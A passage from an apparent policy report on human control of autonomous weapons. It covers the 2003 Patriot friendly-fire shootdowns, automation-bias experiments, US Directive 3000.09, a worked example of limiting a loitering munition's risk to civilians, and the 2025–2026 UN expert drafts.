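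The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The poor connection may also explain why the battery lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Mode 1 would have helped only if that part of the Tornado's transponder still worked, and there is no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission.

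The American inquiry gave a narrower explanation, blaming the failed transponder for the misidentification and finding no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more convincing. The transponder's failure removed a safeguard, but without the broad criteria, an aircraft that failed to answer would have been merely unidentified. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

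### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This worked only as long as everyone remembered that, once a launcher was ready, a battery in automatic mode could fire on its own.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reconstructs the night of 2 April from unnamed Army sources. Riggs was a Texas television reporter who had lived with the battalion before and during the invasion. The screens at Echo Battery showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it, and the battalion's command post also had it on its screens. The tactical director there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

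According to Hawley, the director meant the order only to prepare the batteries. But they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. The order therefore activated the weapon, and the director either did not know it would or forgot under pressure.

There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile paths, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the agreement between batteries was poor confirmation, because the error came from several radars following one aircraft. The interceptor flew towards the supposed missile and switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead. The Exocets off the Falklands had likewise hit whatever their seekers found.

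The accounts differ on some details. Riggs's sources say that the F/A-18 appeared on the screen as a missile, whereas Hawley describes a separate false track and an aircraft in the wrong place. According to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, the military investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. None of the battalion's data recorders were working, so nobody could fully reconstruct the event.

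By pressing a tab on the screen, an operator could call up data showing whether a track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Echo's missiles launched before anyone had checked this data. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in the pair change to a missile as well. Its officers had more time, and despite orders to launch, they held fire and examined the data.

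### Design, command and training

Several things had to go wrong before either aircraft was lost:

| Kind of failure | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The missile criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet, and the cockpit gave no warning of the dead transponder | Radars produced a false missile track, and automatic mode left no further decision once a launcher was ready |
| Command arrangements | The battery lacked a direct link to headquarters and the Mode 1 codes, and planners ignored Patriot positions when setting the return route | Safety depended on standby launchers, and warnings about false tracks had not reached every unit |
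| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with no emphasis on false alarms | The director did not realise what the order would do, and nobody checked the target's speed before launch |

The design had a further weakness that crews could not see on their screens. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but conditions in Iraq were very different. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the system's eleven engagements, even though they amounted to only about one for every 20,500 sorties. As on the supply road, a small error rate matters a great deal when almost everything that passes is something the weapon should not strike.

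Testing would easily miss such a rare outcome. If shootdowns occur at random at that rate, an exercise with 1,000 sorties has only about a 5 per cent chance of producing one. Testers can learn much more by counting false tracks and unanswered IFF queries, which are far more common and give warning of a shootdown.

Ding thinks that better crews would have made little difference, because they had so little time and information to overrule the system. He mostly blames the way the Army bought the system. Its contractor, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers fix the requirements, build the system and only then let soldiers test it. By then it is too late and too expensive to change the basic design. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, similarly calls brittleness a design problem rather than an operator problem, and argues that the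 conditions for good oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

This argument is strongest for the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew had a minute to act, saw a missile symbol and received no identification reply from the aircraft. It is weaker for the F/A-18, because no redesign was needed for the tactical director to know that "ready" meant "fire", and Alpha's officers avoided a similar mistake with the equipment they had. But Alpha's officers had more time than Echo's, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were better trained.

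### What commanders knew before the war

The Army had several warnings. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and argued, without success, with the people who developed the system and its training. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley says such research is far better at predicting what kind of error will occur than when or how often.

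Later warnings were more specific. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes, nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it was still puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

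In the months before the invasion, a battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks. According to an internal Army briefing that Riggs cites, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and doing so could have reduced the problem. Riggs's own battalion in Kuwait also began to see false tracks. An officer there wrote daily reports about them, which he said went to higher command. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

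Different people knew about different parts of the problem. Army testers knew that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, at least one battalion knew about false tracks, and pilots knew that Patriot radars often locked on to them. Nothing in the public record shows that the crew who fired at the Tornado had heard any of this. The commanders above them are harder to excuse, since they could have asked for the test results and collected the units' reports. By 2 April everyone also knew about the Tornado, but White's father told Riggs that this news was the only warning his son and the other pilots received.

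A commander in that position could not have foreseen the particular jet and did not need to. Friendly aircraft sometimes appeared as missiles, they vastly outnumbered real missiles, and a missing IFF reply proved little. A commander who knew this would have had good reason to demand a speed check before making any launcher ready, if the time to impact allowed it.

### Why drills did not teach doubt

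The Patriot crews had passed their training. The British inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but found that they had learned to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The US Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills", in which trainees repeat a fixed procedure until they can perform it quickly and correctly. Units measured success by whether a crew completed the steps and qualified for duty.

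A drill teaches people what to do once they know what they are facing. If every missile symbol in training stands for a real missile, the best response is always to fire, and stopping to check only loses time. Repeating such exercises makes the crew faster but teaches them nothing about when the symbol is wrong. Hawley concludes that such training makes operators brittle in the same way as the software. Both do well in expected situations and fail in unusual ones, where it is most important for a person to step in.

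Instead of drilling trainees, Hawley would give them hard cases, with ambiguous tracks and faults, so that they learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they should look more closely. This takes longer. Automation often increases the need for expertise, because an operator who wants to overrule the software has to understand how it reached its answer. Hawley writes that with a badly trained crew, an automated system is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

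Riggs heard Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait explain that he could not get the Patriot to reproduce the false tracks for training. Crews therefore could not rehearse the fault they were seeing on duty, but they could still have practised checking a track's speed before accepting its symbol.

The day after the shootdown, according to Riggs's sources, Echo's crew saw fifteen ballistic missiles on their screens at once while they had no contact with the command post. They had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, and holding fire was the right decision that day. But teaching crews to distrust the system in general would not solve the problem, because a crew that ignores every missile symbol will also ignore a real missile.

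The US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is sometimes given as an example of a crew trusting its system too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding stresses the ship's confusing displays and the possibility that the computer had given the airliner's track number to another aircraft. On his account, the crew may have believed something the system seemed to show them.

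Hawley himself doubts how much training can achieve. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds. An American general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. A commander therefore has reason to settle as much as possible in advance, including when the battery may be in automatic mode and what has to happen before a launcher becomes ready.

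### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. The Patriots did not fire again during the war, and luckily no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

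Britain ordered every aircraft to confirm its IFF with a ground or air controller after take-off, and required the Tornado's cockpit to warn of every kind of transponder failure. The US Army changed the Patriot's software and displays and increased oversight of decisions to fire. It also accepted that the Patriot can be wrong. Trainees now work through incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications.

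But the Army did not lengthen the training much, and its personnel system still reassigned operators before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and their commanders had taught them. Punishing the director would not have fixed the radars, the mode or the drills.

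*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use similar technology very differently, and that doctrine, training and certification can themselves create too much trust in the technology. It adds that efforts to prevent this can work, but accidents remain possible. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second one. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to several factors, and says heavy fighting that week was straining the crew and their equipment.

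### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

The Patriot crews' trust in their screens is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Two cases cannot show how common this bias is or whether training reduces it, so researchers have tried to measure it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment with a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to identify pictured aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser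 was an AI or a human analyst, and whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing.

When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The pattern fits their theory, but the figures include changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate is not always worse. The researchers also measured people's backgrounds and did not train anyone, so the result cannot show what effect a course would have.

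Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, they estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

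The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. For the civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets adjusted their trust in response to a single sentence about testing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants commanders to use test reports.

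The cadets seemed no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, but these figures are hard to interpret. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, make about 524 trials, and the reported count is 516, nearly all of them. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept that answer may be counted as rejecting correct advice.

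That problem would not explain why the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice. They got 77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to be misled.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that the cadets' training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and more of these cadets than of the civilians had studied science or engineering. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the civilians had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

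### What such experiments can show about combat

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment in the US military, as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. Such opinions do not show what the same people would do when a missile symbol appears on the screen.

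Experiments like these can isolate a cause because each person received an adviser at random, so a difference between answers to an adviser described as well tested and one described as untested comes from the description. They can also show that people differ in how readily they follow bad advice, and that the bias is not fixed.

The cadets' results are much weaker evidence of how often a crew in combat would make the same mistake. A cadet who misidentified a picture lost nothing, while the Patriot crews believed that a missile was about to kill them. The cadets could check the advice against the aircraft's wings and tail, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had only a symbol on a screen and no reply to its identification signal. The cadets also worked alone, with no command post giving orders and no other batteries reporting the same track.

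The advice in the experiment was also wrong in about half the trials, whereas the Patriot had just stopped every Iraqi missile it engaged. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds in war, the experiment may understate the danger from a system that rarely fails.

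No one in these studies had to decide whether to activate a weapon. They judged one aircraft at a time, after seeing the machine's assessment. A Patriot commander has to decide hours earlier whether to use automatic mode, which criteria to load and who may make the launchers ready. A better test would assign experienced officers at random to different kinds of training, then put whole crews through long simulated watches with many friendly aircraft and very few false missiles. The simulator would have to reproduce the system's real faults, which Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait did not have.

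## The United States directive: limits and training before use

The crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 had passed the US Army's training, but at the time the Pentagon had no general policy on what people must know before activating a weapon that can fire by itself. It issued one in November 2012 as Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current text, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous weapons across the Department of Defense. Its central rule is that designers must enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

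The directive does not require a human in the decision cycle, though many people believe it does, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Lawfare, a website on national security law, adds that the directive bans no type of weapon. It sets conditions for testing, approval and training, and a weapon that meets them may select and strike targets without further human approval. In 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a defence official's assurance that a human is always in the loop. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

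### Where the directive stands in late 2026

The department revised the directive in January 2023, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed that as the latest version. The government now uses "Department of War" as a secondary name for the department. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department's secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

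The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what an American commander must do.

The memorandum could make the revision looser or stricter. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster. But it also requires all the AI they adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, that would exclude a munition that uses AI to recognise trucks but has no data link, because nobody could correct it after launch.

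A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would offset them if it compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes the bill, no secretary could remove the phrase by revising the directive. In July, Tan (2026) argued for keeping the existing definitions and tightening them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

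The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set dates for the next steps. The armed forces may therefore need many more trained commanders before anyone outside the military knows what the new directive requires of them.

### Limits on time, area and conditions

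The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, annotates the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He concludes that the department cannot field a weapon with no bounds in time and geography.

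Suppose the commander intends a search of 12 kilometres of the supply road from 2:00 to 2:30. A munition that has found nothing by 2:30 must stop or request operator input. If jamming has cut its link, it can only stop. The commander can add conditions such as daylight or clear air under the directive's "other relevant" limits, but the munition can comply only if it can detect when a condition is no longer met. For example, if its camera cannot distinguish fog from an empty road, the munition will keep searching in fog.

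Like a self-deactivation timer, the clause would not protect the farmer's truck at 2:20. It also sets no maximum duration or area. A commander who intended to search a whole province for a week would satisfy its wording as fully as one who intended to search a single road for half an hour. The ICRC's standard is stricter because the limits must be tight enough for the commander to assess every possible strike. The American clause requires the weapon to stay within the commander's limits, but leaves the quality of those limits to the law of war and to training.

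### Testing, and the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons would work as anticipated. Since 2023 it has required testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The weapons must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.

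The new wording more accurately reflects what tests can establish. If a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a wrong strike, its true rate of wrong strikes could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a wrong strike to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the result applies only to the conditions they tested.

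But "sufficient" does not specify how much evidence is enough. The directive comes closest to an answer in its rules for senior review, which tie the standard of testing to the possible consequences of a wrong strike, so a weapon with a large warhead needs more evidence than one with a small warhead. The directive also requires the Pentagon's research chief to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no figures. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and does not require the lowest possible risk, which would mean never engaging targets. Approval therefore means that somebody judged a certain error rate acceptable for certain uses, not that the weapon is assured to be safe, and the commander needs to know the rate and the uses.

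Before fielding a weapon, developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, which would have helped in 2003. But each correction also makes the weapon different from the one testers examined. The directive therefore requires further testing after changes, to check that critical safety features still work, and monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings.

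### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages.

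A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. If they approved a munition that attacks trucks for use in open desert, using it on a road through farmland would probably fall outside their approval. The commander on the supply road should find out what the approval covers.

The exemptions are wide. The directive does not apply to mines. Autonomous weapons do not need senior review if an operator supervises them, they defend a manned base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and they target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, although that mode led to a pilot's death in 2003. The 2012 version required such a weapon to be located with the people it protected, so that somebody could physically shut it down. The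 2023 version dropped that condition. It also exempts from senior review supervised weapons that defend crewless vehicles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt too. An operator may select a "specific target group", a term the 2023 text defines for the first time, such as a particular column of five trucks. The munition on the supply road counts as autonomous because a model of truck is not a specific target group.

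A missile like the Harpoon also counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is within the seeker's reach when it switches on. That condition failed when a Harpoon hit the *Jagvivek*. For such a missile, the crew's check of the surrounding sea takes the place of the senior officials' review.

The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and since 2023 any one of the approving officials can request a waiver. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reports that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through the review. The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023), another news site, which weapons had gone through it since then. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how strictly the officials apply the review.

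### What the training rules require

Before the three officials approve a weapon for fielding, they must verify that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. Weapons exempt from the review must still have training and doctrine, but these officials do not check either. The directive also requires a display that makes clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, information that the tactical director who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed.

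The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, contains a similar rule. The declaration is not legally binding, but endorsing states undertake to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, including commanders who do not operate it themselves. The training should teach them enough about the system's capabilities and limitations to judge whether to use it in a given context, and should reduce the risk of automation bias.

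British policy gives more detail on what personnel should learn. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires defence personnel to have an understanding of AI systems suited to their role. This may include the right environment for a system, the situations in which nobody should use it, and the ways it can fail. JSP 936, the 2024 directive that puts the policy into practice, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Although the American rule is better at making training a condition of fielding a particular weapon, the British rule gives instructors better guidance on what to teach, because a list of situations in which not to use the weapon is much more useful than a general lesson on limitations.

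None of the three training rules mentions destructive potential. Armies already teach what warheads do, and for an ordinary air strike the staff calculate the likely damage around a known aim point. With an autonomous weapon, the aim point depends on what the weapon finds, so the staff must make that calculation for every place it might strike. The directive's 2012 definition of an "unintended engagement", quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, supports teaching warhead effects and target selection together, because it includes unacceptable collateral damage as well as strikes on the wrong object. A strike that hits the right truck but causes unacceptable harm at a crowded bus stop beside it is therefore an unintended engagement.

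### Questions before activation, worked for one mission

Suppose that at two o'clock a commander wants to destroy trucks carrying ammunition along 12 kilometres of supply road. Two loitering munitions are available. Each has one warhead, a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour and half an hour of search time. An operator can watch their video and abort a strike, but the enemy often jams the link.

| Question | Answer from the staff | The commander's decision |
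|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | | |
| What triggers a strike? | The outline of a six-wheeled truck with a warm engine | Find out who else drives such trucks; a grain cooperative in the village does |
| How reliable is the match? | In dry weather on open roads, it matched 90% of military trucks and 2% of civilian ones | Compare these rates with today's traffic |
| **Limitations** | | |
| What do weather and terrain change? | Low cloud hides the road, and trees hide part of a truck's outline | Cancel if the cloud comes down, and leave out the wooded stretch |
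| Can the enemy fool it? | Plywood trucks with heaters inside pass as real | Check that known decoys stand well away from houses |
| What happens if the link fails? | By default it keeps searching and may strike | Change the setting so that it aborts and comes down in a marsh |
| Has the software changed since the tests? | Monday's update added a new truck model, and nobody has tested it on civilian traffic | Reload the tested version and accept that it will miss the new model |
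| **Destructive potential** | | |
| What can one strike destroy? | Fragments kill within 30 metres, but exploding ammunition could kill within 300 | Keep the search area more than 300 metres from any house |
| How many strikes are possible, and where? | Two; a munition that loses its position could be 50 kilometres away after half an hour | Confirm that it holds fire when it does not know where it is |
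| What harm could follow? | A burning truck on the bridge would cut the village off from its hospital, and drivers may stop to help | Leave out the bridge, and launch the second munition only after looking at the first strike |

Reconnaissance suggests that 6 military and 20 civilian trucks will use the road between two and half past two. At the tested rates, this traffic would produce on average 5.4 correct matches and 0.4 wrong ones, so about 7 per cent of matches would be civilian trucks. If both munitions strike, the chance that at least one hits a civilian truck is about 13 per cent.

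The commander has already excluded the last 4 kilometres of the road, around the village, because of the ammunition. Fifteen of the civilian trucks stay on that stretch, while all the military trucks also use the rest of the road. With only 5 civilian trucks left in the search area, under 2 per cent of matches are civilian, and the chance of hitting at least one civilian truck falls to about 4 per cent. The operator's check could lower that chance further when the link works.

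The same plan would be much worse an hour later. The market closes at three, and based on reconnaissance, the commander can expect 60 civilian trucks and 3 military ones on the open stretch in the next half hour. Nearly a third of the matches would then be civilian, and two strikes would have a slightly more than even chance of hitting at least one civilian truck. So if the launch slips from two o'clock to three, the commander needs to make the decision again.

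Four per cent may be acceptable if the ammunition matters greatly and no other available weapon would do better. Even with the table, the commander has to make that judgement. Most of the answers come from other people, including testers, intelligence staff and whoever loaded Monday's update. Training should teach commanders to insist on the answers and notice when one is missing. In this mission, the untested update is the easiest problem to overlook because the munition looks the same as it did the week before.

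### How far responsible command reaches

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army officer, doubts that a field commander can bear the whole responsibility. *Managing the Inevitability of 'Taking the Man Out of the Loop'* (2016) starts from how the law of war works among soldiers. A commander who sends out a patrol does not choose its targets either. The law relies on responsible command, in which superiors train, discipline and supervise their soldiers so that they will probably make lawful decisions even when out of sight.

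An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's job, but the commander in the field cannot instil judgement or discipline in it. Engineers have largely fixed how it selects targets before it reaches the unit. Corn infers that the effort to secure compliance has to happen earlier, during development, testing and procurement. The people who make decisions at those stages take on part of what commanders do for soldiers, so they need advice from lawyers and experienced commanders. They should field the weapon only when they have good grounds to trust it with the decisions it will take over from soldiers.

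This explains why training the user cannot make up for a weapon's bad design. If a munition cannot tell a grain truck from an army truck, even the best-trained commander can only keep it away from grain trucks. Corn's argument also implies more demanding tests than the directive requires. Besides checking that the weapon recognizes trucks in clear pictures, testers would have to measure how well it makes the decisions a soldier would otherwise make, including difficult ones, such as when a crew climbs out with raised hands.

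The comparison with soldiers has a weakness, because a trained soldier can often recognise an unfamiliar situation and stop to think, which a weapon may be unable to do. Testers can vouch for a weapon only in conditions like those they tried, and procurement officials cannot know when the market closes in a particular village. Doing more of the work during testing and procurement therefore still leaves the field commander to choose the place, time and target profile, as the worked mission shows. It is also unclear whether procurement officials could be liable when a weapon they approved goes wrong.

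A 2021 proposal defines sufficient human control over a weapon as the ability to do what responsible command requires. This definition has the advantage of building on existing law, since Additional Protocol I already requires armed forces to be under a command responsible for the conduct of its subordinates. It also ties vague phrases like "appropriate" judgement to a purpose. For the munition on the supply road, the test would be whether the commander understands it, can confine it, and can withdraw it from use after a bad strike.

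But responsible command is a legal concept developed for the command of people. A commander can order an inquiry into a soldier's conduct, punish the soldier and deter others, but these measures do not affect a munition. The definition must therefore state which duties towards soldiers have an equivalent for weapons. Otherwise the dispute over the meaning of "control" will shift to the meaning of "command".

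### Judgement across the whole engagement

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) accepts the directive's rules on development but finds that it gives commanders little guidance on when, where and how to use an autonomous weapon. Deveraux wants the department to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activation and instead define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement process, starting with planning.

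The proposal has four parts. Certification means that people who plan for or use these weapons receive special training and a recorded qualification, under one organisation with overall responsibility. Authority means that a certified staff exercises the judgement needed for launch through a lawful planning process, as with other destructive munitions. Deveraux warns against reserving that authority for unnecessarily senior officers. Restrictions include some general limits on targets and situations, but most come from a checklist that requires each unit to set limits for its own mission. Accountability means that units must report and investigate unintended strikes and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

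The last part would have been valuable before the Patriot shootdowns, when warnings did not reach every unit. The checklist is also sensible because safe limits vary widely by location.

Deveraux's underlying claim is weaker. He argues that humans are always in control of these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. By that standard, the Navy was in control of the Harpoon that hit the *Jagvivek*, and it is hard to imagine a weapon that nobody controls. The four parts are useful only because they demand more than this. Certification has its own limit, as the Patriot crews' training showed. Planning is limited too, because a road can look quite different three hours after a staff has carefully planned for it.

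Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects to basing the rules on human decisions at all. Machine-learning weapons respond to countless features of their surroundings, often in ways that nobody can inspect, so the rules must cover more than what an individual intended. This objection is strong for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, but weaker for the Harpy, because its users can read its list of radar signals before launch.

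Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes recording a commander's judgement before activation in an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients write down what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Commanders would deliberate while they have time, then authorise particular actions under particular future conditions. This suits weapons that act too fast for anyone to follow, and those that search for so long that no operator could stay alert. For the supply road, the document could contain the completed table, the search area and the conditions for aborting, so that investigators would know what the commander knew at two o'clock.

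The medical comparison is weaker in two respects. Patients accept risks for themselves, whereas the commander accepts them for a farmer who has not agreed to them. A doctor can also see that the patient who wrote a care directive never imagined the present situation, and can ask the family, while a munition just carries out the conditions it received. An advance control directive should therefore state what the munition does when none of its conditions clearly applies, and the safest default is to hold fire.

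Devitt's title moves the emphasis from control of each action to command, which means setting a purpose and limits and answering for the result. That describes what a commander can do with a munition already 30 kilometres away. But command normally assumes a subordinate who understands the purpose behind an order. A lieutenant told to stop ammunition reaching the front would need no further instructions to let a truck full of children pass, while the munition would need a sensor that could detect the children and a rule against attacking them.

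## The United Nations experts' text of 2026

The American directive binds only American forces, so states have also tried to agree on common rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which the 1996 mine protocol belongs, has 128 member states. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block any sentence in its text.

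In September 2026 the group adopted a report that the United States, Russia, China and India accepted. The report omitted several provisions from earlier drafts that would have given a commander more guidance on what to foresee.

### The draft of December 2025

The experts negotiated over a "rolling text", which their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, sets out wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus, on the understanding that no part would be final until the whole text was.

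The draft's main rule on foresight forbids using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances of their use. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I already bans attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The draft explicitly adds that the attacker must be able to anticipate those effects, a requirement the ICRC has to derive by argument. A commander who cannot predict that grain trucks will match the weapon's target profile cannot limit the harm to their drivers. Because the rule refers to the circumstances of use, it could allow a munition over an empty desert but forbid the same munition on a road to a market.

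The draft also lists measures that states "should" take:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission;
- ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
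- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects;
- train operators and those in the responsible chain of command, so that they understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

On the supply road, the first measure would require the commander to limit the target to military trucks, the area to a stretch of road, the time to half an hour and the number of strikes to two. The second would keep a munition that had found no target from moving its search to the village. The third is looser because of its "and/or", so a munition that nobody can recall could satisfy it by destroying itself when its fuel ran out.

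The training measure goes further than the American and British rules because commanders should also understand the weapon's "anticipated effects in different circumstances". Those effects include what happens when a warhead hits an ammunition truck beside a bus stop.

### The July draft and the dispute over predictability

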